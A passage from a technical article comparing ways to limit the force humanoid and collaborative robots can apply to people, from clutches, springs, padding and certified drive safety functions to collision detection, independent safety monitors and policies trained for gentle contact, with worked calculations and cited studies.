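| 50 N·m | 100 N | 778 N | 500 N |
| 20 N·m | 40 N | 712 N | 429 N |
| 0 N·m | 0 N | 671 N | 387 N |

In the bottom row, the current limit amounts to switching the motor off at the instant of contact. The force still reaches 671 N because the rotor is already moving and the gearbox transmits its momentum to the hand. No current limit can bring the force below 671 N at this speed, but even the 50 N·m clutch does. All six forces still exceed the 280 N that the standard allows for brief contact with the hand. The clutch takes the rotor out of the impact but does not reduce the limb's mass or speed.

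Haddadin and colleagues drove several robots into a dummy head, including a 54 kg KUKA arm whose tool sat on a breakaway flange, a mount that gives way above a set force. The KUKA arm scored lower on the head injury measure than the much lighter LWR III because only the 1.4 kg flange and striker took part in the impact. A flange at the wrist doesn't protect someone hit by the forearm or elbow, so in 2011 Lauzier and Gosselin proposed a clutch in series with each motor.

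Real gearboxes flex, which reduces the benefit of a clutch. When the LWR III hit the dummy head at 2 m/s, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the torque in the joint began to rise. The arm's gears and torque sensors flexed enough to decouple the rotor from the impact, so a clutch could hardly have reduced the peak. Haddadin and colleagues add that this does not hold for very stiff, heavy industrial robots. The benefit of a clutch therefore depends on how stiff the joint already is. A clutch could help even a fairly flexible joint when the robot hits a soft body part, because the impact lasts longer.

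### Springs in the joint

A designer can also make the joint springy. In 1995, Pratt and Williamson described the series elastic actuator, which has a spring between the gearbox and the limb. The spring's twist shows how much torque is passing through the joint, so the controller can regulate torque by measuring the angle of twist.

Suppose the shoulder in the example has a spring of 300 N·m per radian. If the limb stops dead while the motor side keeps turning at 2 radians per second, the spring twists by 0.02 radians in 10 milliseconds. This adds 6 N·m at the shoulder and 12 N at the hand, so the rotor contributes little to a short impact. In a longer contact, the motor can wind the spring up until it transmits the motor's full torque, so the spring only delays that torque.

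The spring also stores energy, about 4.2 joules (τ²/2k) at 50 N·m. If it suddenly released all of that into the limb, the hand would reach about 2 m/s, twice the speed in the collision example. Haddadin and colleagues warn that a robot can use springs in this way to move faster than its motors could drive it. They conclude that, at maximum speed, a compliant joint is more dangerous than a stiff one and needs extra control and planning to stay safe. Mechanical end stops could limit the twist and therefore the stored energy, but the joint would be stiff whenever it reached them.

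The spring also reduces precision. A load of 50 N·m twists it by nearly 10 degrees and moves the hand by about 8 centimetres. The controller can measure and correct a steady error, but the limb bounces on the spring at about four cycles per second, which makes quick, accurate movements difficult. But the spring protects the gearbox. In the DLR tests, impacts at 1 m/s and above pushed the joint torque past its rated maximum for several milliseconds, and a softer joint would have reduced that load.

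Bicchi and Tonietti tried to recover the lost precision in 2004 with variable stiffness. The joint is stiff for slow, exact work and soft for fast movements, when a collision would be worse. One way to build this is with two motors that pull against each other through springs, like the muscles on either side of an elbow. Suppose each spring pulls with a force cx² when stretched by x, and both start with a stretch p. Turning the joint stretches one spring by q and relaxes the other by the same amount, so the restoring force is

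c(p + q)² − c(p − q)² = 4cpq

The stiffness is therefore 4cp, and the motors can raise it by pulling harder against each other. This takes two motors per joint. It also lets the controller set the stiffness, so a faulty or badly trained controller could make the joint stiff just before a fast impact.

In 2004, Zinn, Khatib and colleagues divided a joint's work between two motors. A large motor near the robot's base supplies slow, strong torque through a spring, and a small motor at the joint makes the quick corrections that the spring would smooth out. In an impact, the person feels the limb and the small motor, but the spring isolates them from the large motor's inertia. The arm keeps its payload and much of its precision, but the large motor can still press hard on someone the arm has trapped.

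The original evidence for both designs overstated the danger of ordinary arms. Haddadin and colleagues point out that both teams calculated the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash tests, using acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. The formula raises acceleration to the power 2.5, so the error made their scores about 300 times too high. Haddadin and colleagues also simulated a hard blow to the head from the LWR III at three joint stiffnesses, none above its own, and the score was 28.8 each time. They expect softer joints to help more with softer parts of the body, such as a person's arm.

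### Less gearing and lighter limbs

Since reflected inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio, a designer can reduce it by using less gearing and a stronger motor. If a 10:1 gearbox replaces the 100:1 gearbox in the example, the motor has to produce ten times the torque. A rotor ten times as long can produce that torque, but it also has ten times the inertia. The square of the gear ratio falls by a factor of 100, so the reflected inertia drops to a tenth, from the equivalent of 4 kg at the hand to 0.4 kg.

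Such a joint is usually easy to push back by hand because the gears add little friction, which helps someone who is trapped. Under MHLW's guidance, one way to rule out a trapping hazard is to show that a person can be freed by muscle power with the robot's drives off. However, the joint needs a much heavier motor, which produces about ten times the heat when it holds a steady load. The motor and its electronics, not the low gearing, still set the maximum torque. An unbalanced arm that moves easily by hand will also fall when the power fails.

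Tendons make a limb lighter by letting its motors sit elsewhere. 1X's Neo, a humanoid intended for homes, moves its joints with motors that pull on tendons. In the example arm, moving a 1 kg elbow motor from 0.3 metres along the limb into the torso would reduce the equivalent mass at the hand by 0.36 kg and the gravitational torque at the shoulder by nearly 3 N·m. But the rotor is still connected to the limb, and a taut tendon transmits its inertia much as a gear does, so tendons work best with low gearing. They also stretch and wear, and their maximum pull still depends on the motor.

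### Soft covers

Padding acts at the point of contact, so it can soften the part of the impact that comes from the limb itself. Haddadin and colleagues found that soft covering was effective against hard, fast impacts, where softer joints had made no difference and collision detection had been too slow.

In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured how much soft padding reduces the force of a collision. They recorded 2,250 collisions involving two collaborative arms and a 255 kg conventional industrial robot, with and without an air-filled commercial skin that can also trigger a stop. In brief impacts, the padding alone cut the force by about 40%. When the robot pressed against something fixed, they could not separate the skin's effect from the collaborative arms' own collision response.

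In their model, the gain comes from the energy the skin absorbs. Over its hard electronics housing, the skin has a stiffness of about 3,000 N/m and can compress by 16 millimetres, which absorbs ½ × 3,000 × 0.016², or 0.38 joules. Under the sustained limit of 140 N, a hand is allowed to absorb only 0.13 joules. The skin therefore doubles the calculated speed limit for a UR10e arm striking a trapped hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. Under the brief limit of 280 N, the speed limit rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s, a smaller gain because the hand is allowed to absorb more energy.

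The skin is fully compressed at 48 N in this model. Above that, almost all of the pressing force reaches the person, though the skin may still spread it over a wider area. Padding therefore complements a clutch or a weak motor, which limits the sustained push but does not soften the impact of a moving limb. Padding adds weight, 1.8 kg on the UR10e, and is hard to fit to the fingers and tools, the parts that touch people most.

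### One setting for every task

A friction clutch keeps transmitting roughly its set torque while it slips, so it can hold any load below the limit and lets a heavier one sink. Critics of slip clutches often object that a robot could injure someone by dropping a heavy box on their feet, which is a fair objection to clutches that disengage completely. After a clutch slips, the motor's sensor no longer gives the limb's correct position, so the robot needs a second sensor on the limb side.

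Choosing the setting is harder, because a torque limit high enough for lifting can be too high to prevent injury. Suppose the example shoulder has a 50 N·m clutch and no balancing spring. Holding the arm horizontal takes 13.7 N·m, and a 5 kg box in the hand takes another 24.5 N·m. That leaves about 12 N·m for acceleration, which is not much for a robot that has to work at a useful pace. If the robot pushes the box down onto someone's hand, the weight of the arm and box adds to the motor's torque. The total is 88 N·m, or about 177 N at the robot's hand, which is above the 140 N limit for sustained pressing.

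A balancing spring attached directly to the limb supports the arm's own weight, so the designer can set the clutch 13.7 N·m lower without reducing the payload. The setting must still allow for the payload's weight in both directions. This may be acceptable for a robot that handles only light parts, as Nextage and the other 80 W machines are built to do. A general-purpose humanoid, however, might carry a crate one minute and pass someone a cup the next. An adjustable clutch could suit both tasks, but part of the control system would have to adjust it, so the protection would no longer be purely mechanical.

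## The case for certified electronics between the controller and the motor

Makers of collaborative arms mostly use electronics to limit force. Unlike a clutch setting, an electronic limit can change with the task. According to DGUV, installers can normally adjust a collaborative robot's safety limits, except on miniature robots that are safe by design. But the electronics have to be separate from the controller that plans the motion, keep protecting people after any single fault, and carry a reliability rating.

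The UR10e arm, for example, has four safety presets. Svarny and colleagues, who used this arm in their skin tests, give the limits for two of them. The least restrictive lets the tool move at up to 5 m/s and push with up to 250 N, and the arm may take up to one second to stop. The second most restrictive lowers these limits to 0.75 m/s, 120 N and 0.3 seconds.

The limits apply whatever the user's program does, so they would also apply to a neural network sending the commands. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026) tested their own collision software on a UR10e, an arm whose internal safety controller halts it when the motor current passes a threshold or the arm strays from its path. Even on the least restrictive preset, the safety controller sometimes halted the arm before it had obeyed the researchers' own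 stop command. They had to lay 3 centimetres of foam on their measuring device to finish the experiment.

### Two channels and a failure rate

DGUV expects a force-limited arm to monitor its torque or force, its speed and its position. Each type of monitoring is a safety function, meaning a control function built and rated to a functional-safety standard, and has to meet category 3 and performance level d (PL d) of ISO 13849-1.

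In a Category 3 layout, two channels each have their own input, logic and way of stopping the motor, and they check each other, so a single broken part cannot disable the force limit. Suppose the limit at a shoulder is 50 N·m. Each channel reads its own sensor and stops the arm if the reading exceeds 50 N·m. If one channel reads 30 N·m and the other 45 N·m, neither has reached the limit, but the arm stops anyway because at least one sensor must be wrong.

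The air-filled skin that Svarny and colleagues tested works in a similar way. Each pad contains two microcontrollers and two sets of pressure sensors, and it acts as a switch in two separate safety circuits. A pump keeps the pad slightly above atmospheric pressure, so a puncture stops the robot instead of leaving a patch that cannot detect contact.

PL d is the second-highest of five reliability grades. It means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to the compliance site Certifico's summary of the standard. The higher rate is one failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of non-stop running. If 10,000 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours a year, a safety function at PL d would fail dangerously between 2 and 20 times a year across the fleet.

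A dangerous failure here means that the limit fails to act when needed, whether or not anyone is injured. Even if the learned policy pushed against its limit constantly, this protection would fail no more often than the electronics. This is the approach's main attraction for a robot run by a neural network, because engineers can estimate a circuit's failure rate far more easily than a network's.

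Two channels can still fail together if their sensors make the same error, for example when two identical sensors drift as the joint heats up. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that a performance level also depends on how well the system detects its own faults, on the quality of its software and on measures against a common cause disabling both channels. To make a shared error less likely, a designer might have one channel measure motor current and the other measure the twist of a spring in the joint.

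### Cutting and capping torque at the drive

A safety controller needs a reliable way to act on the motor. IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), better known as IEC 61800-5-2, covers the safety functions that a manufacturer can build into the motor drive. The most relevant are these:

| Function | What the drive does |
|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Stops supplying the current that produces torque |
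| Safe stop 1 | Brakes the motor, then switches to safe torque off |
| Safe stop 2 | Brakes the motor, then holds it still under power and monitors it |
| Safely limited speed | Prevents the motor from exceeding a set speed |
| Safely limited torque | Prevents the motor from exceeding a set torque |

The three stopping functions correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2, as the safety-equipment maker Pilz sets out.

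Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) argues that the drive is especially well suited to removing torque. The motors in most robots keep turning under power only while the drive switches current from one winding to the next, and a single failed transistor cannot reproduce that switching pattern.

However, Schneider Electric notes that the motor coasts after safe torque off, and that outside forces can keep it moving. A raised arm may therefore sink, and a walking robot will probably fall.

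Not every drive offers safely limited torque, which seems the obvious choice for a robot that touches people. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety sub-functions according to EN 61800-5-2* (2025) lists safe torque off, safely limited speed and a safe limit on acceleration, but no limit on torque. A robot maker may therefore have to build the torque limit into a separate safety controller. Often, ordinary software keeps the torque below the limit, and the certified part stops the motor if the software fails to.

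The standard does not cover cyber security, and it explicitly excludes whether the commands sent to the drive are valid. A certified drive will enforce a limit of 500 N·m as reliably as one of 50 N·m, so the protection also depends on who may change the limit.

### How an arm detects a collision

A torque limit high enough for useful work can still hurt a person, so most collaborative arms also detect unexpected torque, which lets them stop at a much lower force.

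The arm measures the torque at each joint, either with a sensor or from the motor current, and calculates the torque its own motion should need. For the 4 kg arm in the previous section, holding itself horizontal takes 13.7 N·m. If accelerating upwards takes another 2 N·m, the arm should need 15.7 N·m. A sensor reading of 27.7 N·m leaves 12 N·m unexplained, which corresponds to a force of 24 N pushing back on the hand, half a metre from the joint. If the threshold is 10 N·m, the arm registers a collision.

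In practice, acceleration is hard to measure, because computing it from joint angles amplifies noise. Many robots use momentum instead. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies this method to legged robots. For a single joint with constant inertia, it comes down to

r = K [ p − p₀ − ∫ (τ − τ_g + r) dt ]

where p is the joint's angular momentum, p₀ its starting value, τ the measured torque, τ_g the torque needed against gravity, and K a gain chosen by the engineer. The integral predicts how much momentum the known torques should have produced. Differentiating both sides gives

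dr/dt = K (τ_ext − r)

so r, called the residual, follows the external torque τ_ext with a delay of about 1/K. No acceleration appears in the calculation.

With the gain K at 200 per second, a steady external torque of 12 N·m takes 9 milliseconds to push the residual past a threshold of 10 N·m, and a torque of 50 N·m takes about 1 millisecond. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets through more noise, which causes false alarms. The arm can repeat the calculation every millisecond, since *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a 1,000 Hz torque loop as the usual basis for collision detection.

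Once the residual passes the threshold, the robot needs time to react and stop the limb. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) measured delays of 9 to 58 milliseconds between contact and detection. In one test, the robot hit a flexible traffic cone at up to 0.9 m/s, detected the contact within 10 milliseconds and produced a peak force of 80 N. *SafePR* (2025) reports that a similar robot ended collisions within 50 to 75 milliseconds, using only joint angles and motor currents. Both machines were parallel robots, in which several legs move one platform while the motors stay in the base. A humanoid's arm usually carries some of its own motors, so it has more mass to stop.

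### When the impact comes before the reaction

These reaction times are too long for hard impacts. In the previous section's example, an arm with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a hand trapped against a table at 1 m/s. The tissue behaves like a spring, and the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation:

t = (π/2) √(m/k) = (π/2) √(6 / 75,000) ≈ 0.014 s

The peak comes 14 milliseconds after first contact, whatever the speed. With the motor switched off from the instant of contact, it is 671 N. Suppose instead that the robot reacted with no delay at all and drove the joint backwards with 50 N·m, which pulls the hand back with 100 N. The peak would then be

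F = −100 + √(100² + 75,000 × 6 × 1²) ≈ 578 N

That is still twice the 280 N permitted for brief contact with a hand, so no collision detector could make an impact at this speed acceptable.

Measurements on real arms also show that stopping on contact reduces the force, but not enough. Thumm and colleagues write that it is too slow to reduce the first force spike much and mainly helps against clamping. Svarny and colleagues drove a KUKA collaborative arm into a fixed measuring device at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s. When unexpected torque triggered an immediate power cut, the force could still reach nearly 400 N. With neither that stop nor a protective skin, it exceeded the device's 500 N limit even at low speeds.

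In the same experiments, the robot's own force setting was a poor guide to the force of an impact. Switching the bare UR10e from the preset that allows 250 N to the one that allows 120 N lowered the peak force by only 7% on average. The type of stop mattered much more. The peak was 10% lower than for the bare arm when the skin triggered an ordinary protective stop and 56% lower when it triggered an emergency stop, although the reaction times were similar. The emergency stop also prevented the arm from bouncing back, so the arm kept pressing on the device, though with less than the 140 N allowed for sustained contact with a hand. The KUKA arm pressed with more than 140 N in some tests.

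Defenders of the electronic approach can answer that, according to DGUV, an arm normally needs certified speed monitoring as well as force monitoring, because the system takes time to react. In the example, with the motor off at contact, reducing the speed from 1 to 0.42 m/s lowers the peak force to 280 N. Reaction time matters less when the robot hits a softer part of the body. At DGUV's stiffness of 10 N/mm, the force on an abdomen pressed against a wall takes about 38 milliseconds to peak, which leaves a fast detector some time to act.

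### Payloads, friction and false alarms

The detector also depends on a correct model of the robot and its load. Suppose the arm holds a 2 kg box 0.7 metres from the shoulder, but someone has entered a payload of zero. The box adds 13.7 N·m that the model omits. With a threshold of 10 N·m, the arm would stop as though it had hit someone. With a threshold of 20 N·m, it would keep working but become less sensitive to upward pushes. If it lowered the box onto a person's hand, the hand's upward push would first have to cancel the box's weight, so the arm would stop at about 48 N instead of 29 N.

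A factory arm usually handles the same few parts, so an installer can enter their weights once, but a humanoid's payload changes with its task. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, named payload control among seven safety problems that keep humanoids inside work cells. If the learned policy supplied the weight, the detector would depend on the part it is supposed to guard against. The safety controller could instead estimate the weight while the arm holds the object still, or assume the heaviest permitted load and accept a less sensitive detector. The fixed torque ceiling requires no payload information.

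Fast motion causes a similar problem. Errors in the modelled inertia and friction produce larger torque errors when the arm accelerates hard, so the engineer has to raise the threshold or accept false stops. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) describes model-based detection as sensitive to noise and laborious to tune, and reviews neural networks trained to detect collisions instead. These networks may well detect contact better, but a safeguard that used one would no longer be a non-learned backstop.

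A detection threshold, like any torque limit, permits more force the closer the contact is to the joint. The robot cannot always correct for this, because joint torques alone may not be enough to locate the contact. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* gives the example of a two-joint limb moving in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (two for the force and one for its position) but the joints supply only two measurements.

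Standard industrial practice is to stop a robot at any detected contact. Rustler and colleagues instead used software that estimated each collision's force from the speed and effective mass of the part of the arm that was hit, and let the arm continue if the estimate was below the ISO limit. This raised productivity in a mock pick-and-place task by over 45%. But the method needs an accurate model of the robot and advance information about which obstacles could trap a person. On the real arm, it made a decision about every 40 milliseconds. The method can avoid unnecessary stops, but the robot would still need certified limits at a lower level of control.

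### A simple monitor over an untrusted controller

Putting a simple, trusted safeguard around a complicated controller is an old idea in software engineering. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a general version called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can fully verify. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its present state, and switches to it before that becomes impossible. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose newer flight-control software had a backup based on the proven control laws of the 747.

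For a robot arm, the simple controller can be a brake. Suppose the hand is moving towards someone at 1 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s². It takes 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 32 centimetres in that time. The robot can therefore stop before contact if the gap is more than 42 centimetres. If the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, the gap can shrink by another 2.6 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking at about 45 centimetres. It can do this using the robot's speed, its braking ability and the distance to the person, without any information about why the policy moved the hand.

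The monitor suits learned policies because its guarantee depends on the robot's mechanics, which engineers understand, rather than on the network, so the developer can retrain the network every week without changing the monitor.

Thumm and colleagues built a shield of this kind for arms controlled by autonomous agents, including ones trained by reinforcement learning. In each control cycle, the shield adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the agent's proposed next step and calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time. If they cannot touch, or if the robot would be slow enough to stay below the energy limits for the body part concerned, the robot carries out the step. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check. As long as the robot starts from a safe state, it always has a verified way to stop.

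The guarantee depends on measuring the person's position with a known maximum error. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system for this. A humanoid that locates people with a neural network would have no guaranteed limit on that error. Monitors that use only the robot's own joint sensors avoid this problem, but they have to work as if someone could be within reach at any time.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) proposes a monitor that limits energy and does not need an accurate model of the robot. The software starts with an energy budget, for example the 1.6 joules that the chest may absorb in the standard's model. In each control cycle, it deducts the work the motors do to speed up the arm, which is force times speed times the length of the cycle. A push of 50 N at 0.5 m/s uses 0.025 joules per millisecond.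 Braking returns energy to the budget. If a command would exceed the remaining budget, the software scales the command down, to zero if necessary. This caps the arm's energy, which a torque limit does not do. Benzi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and a manufacturer would still have to turn it into a certified safety function.

All these designs need a fallback that is itself safe. A bolted-down arm can stop, but a robot that has to balance has no equally simple option.

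### The thrashing robots of 2025

Two videos from 2025 show why engineers want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the learned controller. In the first, which circulated in May, an H1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree hangs from a frame in a factory and suddenly begins to flail. According to heise's *Malfunction*, two engineers dodged the blows, one of them switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt.

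The cause of that incident is uncertain. heise thought a coding error likely. Unnamed engineers cited in Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* said that the balance software registered the pull of the tether on the robot's head as a fall, and that it commanded stronger and stronger corrections because the tether kept them from working. New Atlas suggests the same mechanism only as a possibility.

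The cause of the second incident, in July, is better sourced. A robot belonging to REK, a robot-fighting company, thrashed while hanging from a crane and brought the crane down. Cix Liv, who runs the fights, explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to Futurism's *I'm so sorry*. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) identifies the robot as an H1, while Futurism thought it was Unitree's smaller G1. Ngo adds that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

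Liv's explanation fits how developers train these policies. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) notes that most recent work on learned walking assumes that the robot touches the ground only with its feet. A policy trained this way learns that moving a leg shifts the body. In the air, the body does not respond to leg movements as expected, so the policy may keep commanding larger corrections, which the feedback loop beneath it turns into torque. With the stiffness of 200 N·m per radian used earlier, a joint 60 degrees from its target would receive a command of about 209 N·m, unless something capped it.

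Hanging was also an ordinary situation for the robot. MYBOTSHOP's *H1 User Manual* describes switching it on while it hangs from a gantry as one of the normal ways to start it. Neither incident came with published torque measurements, so the videos cannot prove that the motors reached their maximum. They do suggest that a policy can command violent motion in an everyday situation that its training left out. In August 2026, humanoids also thrashed and crashed into barriers during preparations for two events in Beijing, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

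An independent speed monitor could have cut power to the motors of both suspended robots within a fraction of a second, and their frames would have held them up. Such a monitor is harder to set for a robot standing on its feet. A robot that stumbles may have to throw out an arm or a leg quickly and forcefully, and a monitor that measures only speed and torque cannot distinguish this from thrashing.

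## The case for training the controller to be gentle

A fixed force limit has to be high enough for the heaviest task a robot does. The clutch in the earlier example was strong enough for lifting a 5 kg box, so it also let the robot's hand press on a person with 177 N. A hug takes perhaps 10 N, but an engineer can't set the limit that low, because just holding the arm horizontal takes the equivalent of 27 N at the hand. Researchers who train humanoid controllers therefore argue that the controller should learn how hard to push. They want it to control force across the whole body, since a hug involves the forearms and shoulders as well as the hands.

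Most current controllers have learned to be stiff, because developers usually reward a humanoid for copying recorded human movements closely and for resisting disturbances. In *Compliant GMT*, Parsuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that when such a robot meets an unexpected contact, it pushes forcefully towards its target position. *CompliantBot* (2026) aims instead for a robot that carries on with its task, gives way while someone is pushing it, and resumes when they stop.

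### How a network that outputs angles can give way

Most of these policies output joint targets, not torques, so they can soften a push only by moving the target. If a person holds the robot's hand back, the target has to move back too. Parsuram and colleagues use a simple rule for how far:

x = x_ref + F/K

Here x_ref is where the hand would be without the contact, F is the force of the person's push, and K is the stiffness, which the user sets between 40 and 600 N/m. A 20 N push moves the hand 50 centimetres at the softest setting and about 3 centimetres at the stiffest.

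In simulation, the developer knows the force of the push, F, exactly. A real humanoid often has no sensor that measures it, so the network has to estimate it from recent joint movements and its own recent commands.

### GentleHumanoid

The best-known attempt to teach a humanoid this skill comes from Stanford. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a policy for Unitree's G1, a humanoid of about 35 kg. For each hand, elbow and shoulder, they simulated an imaginary 0.1 kg mass that moves under two forces:

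M ẍ = f_drive + f_interact

The driving force is a damped spring that pulls the mass towards its place in the recorded movement. The interaction force represents the person and is also a spring, whose stiffness varied between 5 and 250 N/m. If the robot is pressing on someone, this spring is anchored at the point of first contact, so the force grows as the robot pushes further in. If someone is moving the robot's arm, the anchor comes from recordings of human postures, which keeps the forces on the hand, elbow and shoulder consistent. The simulated person left the robot alone 40% of the time and otherwise acted on both arms, one arm or a single point. Training rewarded the policy when the robot moved as the imaginary masses did.

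A spring pulls harder the further it stretches, so the team capped the driving force. During training, they picked a new cap between 5 and 15 N every five seconds and gave the policy the current value as an input, which lets a user choose the cap later. The spring's stiffness is set so that it reaches the cap 5 centimetres from the target. With a cap of 10 N, the stiffness is 200 N/m. If a person held the hand 20 centimetres from its target, the spring alone would pull with 40 N, but the cap limits this to 10 N.

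Lu and colleagues checked the range against the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066. A force of 15 N on a 0.25 cm² patch gives 60 N/cm², below the limits of 120 N/cm² for the chest and 160 N/cm² for the back and shoulders. Over a more realistic 16 cm², the pressure is about 9 kPa, between that of a child's soft hug (under 7 kPa) and a strong one (about 18 kPa). They checked the torso and arms but not the face, and they assumed that the robot's real force stays at the cap.

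Nothing on the finished robot enforces the force cap. The cap limits a force in the training model, and the joints can still produce their full torque if the network outputs a distant target. Even in training, the penalty for excessive force began only 10 N above the cap, so a policy set to 15 N could reach 25 N without being penalized.

The results on the real robot were nevertheless good. The team pushed the robot's wrist with a force gauge to compare the gentle policy with two others. Moving the arm took a peak of 24.6 N with an ordinary motion-copying policy and 51.1 N with one trained to withstand pushes of up to 30 N on the hands. Both shifted the torso instead of letting the arm give way. With its cap set to 10 N, the gentle policy yielded at about that force in several arm positions. It also kept its forces steady while hugging a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, even when the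 mannequin stood in the wrong place. With a cap of 5 N, it held a balloon. The other two policies squeezed the balloon until the robot lost its balance and dropped it. The gentle policy sometimes overshot its cap by 1 to 3 N, which the team attributes to differences between the simulation and the real robot.

All of these were slow contacts. The policy updates its targets every 20 milliseconds, but the force on a trapped hand peaked after 14 milliseconds in the earlier example of a 6 kg arm. A policy at this rate can't soften such an impact by reacting to it, so the arm has to be moving slowly when it makes contact.

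### A gentle approach, with a filter on the output

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small collaborative arm to be gentle. The arm picks objects such as screws out of a person's open palm, so it can hardly avoid touching the hand. The policy learned by trial and error in simulation. When the team rewarded it only for reaching the hand, it pressed with more than 50 N in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding a reward for low contact force cut this to 13%. Further rewards for smooth movement and for taking smaller steps near the hand cut it to 0.2%.

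The team did not rely on the policy alone, because random variation in its actions could still produce unsafe movements. They added a filter, a piece of conventional code that passes the network's safe commands unchanged and alters the others as little as possible. This one keeps the gripper's kinetic energy within a budget:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 J

With the mass set at 0.93 kg, the highest permitted speed is 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.80 m/s without changing the direction.

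Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects, each in two positions. The peak force stayed below 7 N in 95% of the handovers and below 10 N in all of them. However, the participants had been told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In separate tests, the robot missed its target by several centimetres on average. The filter was on throughout, so the trials can't separate its effect from the policy's.

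The filter probably contributed little to the low forces. Mulkana and colleagues chose the energy budget by experiment and write that it keeps the force below 50 N. The ISO collision model disagrees. If all 0.30 joules go into a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the peak force is

F = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 N

To guarantee a 50 N limit, the energy budget would have to be about 0.017 joules, which allows a speed of only 0.19 m/s. The calculation also depends on an accurate mass. If the arm behind the gripper adds 2 kg, the hand carries 0.94 joules at the same permitted speed, about three times the budget. The low forces in the trials therefore probably came from the policy's slow approach and the participants' care, neither of which the filter guarantees.

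A filter that limits force directly is harder to build. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) explains that a robot's dynamics change abruptly when it touches something or starts to slide, so a single mathematical guarantee often stops being valid at that moment. Limiting speed before contact avoids this problem, but the resulting force still depends on what the robot hits.

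### Good averages and bad worst cases

None of the 360 handovers exceeded 10 N, but that is too few to rule out rare events. If the trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 120, at 95% confidence. A robot doing 60 handovers an hour could then exceed 10 N about once every two hours. Small excesses would not matter, but the trials can't rule out larger forces at the same rate. For comparison, a safety function at performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million handovers would take about three million handovers without a failure.

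The gap between typical and worst cases is clearest in *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its task, which involves no people and exists only in simulation, an arm has to touch four regions of a rubber-and-metal ring with a probe while keeping the force below 60 N. The team started with a policy that imitated 800 demonstrations, then improved it by trial and error, with a penalty for excessive force. They compared the improved policy with the original and two other imitation-trained policies over 50 attempts each.

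| Policy | Median peak force (N) | Highest force (N) | Attempts above 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ACT) | 105.4 | 8,452.5 | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 6.8 | 3,144.6 | 56% |
| π0.5 | 8.4 | 7,349.0 | 88% |
| After force training (PAC-ACT) | 20.7 | 120.9 | 6% |

Force training cut the median force from 105 to 21 N and raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. The highest force fell by a factor of 70 but was still twice the threshold, and three attempts in 50 exceeded 60 N. A low median does not mean that a policy is safe, because the two policies with the lowest medians had peaks above 3,000 N.

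The medians are also hard to interpret. If 88% of π0.5's attempts went above 60 N, the median of each attempt's highest force can't be 8.4 N. Pang and colleagues must have calculated it in some other way, so the highest force and the share of attempts above 60 N are better guides than the medians.

A force reward can also be too weak to prevent hard contact. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, trained a G1 to hug, shake hands, link arms, give high-fives and pat people on the back. Their simulated partner has a solid body, so every touch produces a reaction force. An intended contact earns the full force reward of 1 between 5 and 50 N. Above 50 N, the reward shrinks according to

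r = e^(−0.05(F − 50))

At 70 N the robot still receives a reward of 0.37, and at 100 N it receives 0.08. Pressing too hard on an intended spot therefore reduces the reward but never brings a penalty. Touching the wrong spot does bring a penalty, but only 0.5 for a force of 100 N. The force term also has only a tenth the weight of the term for bringing the right body parts together. A policy trained this way will apply some excess force if that helps it complete the hug.

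The real robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a human partner. Shibata and colleagues report no measurements of how hard it touched anyone, and they leave for future work a way for the robot to break off safely when a partner pulls away.

### A force limit outside the network

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, also let a network control contact, but a fixed rule limits the force. They object that making a robot less stiff can't bound the force by itself, because the network may still output a distant target. Their arm learned to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The network proposes movements ten times a second, and a conventional controller beneath it, running 500 times a second, converts them into forces and applies the limit

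F_lim = F_max [α + (1 − α) e^(−F/θ)]

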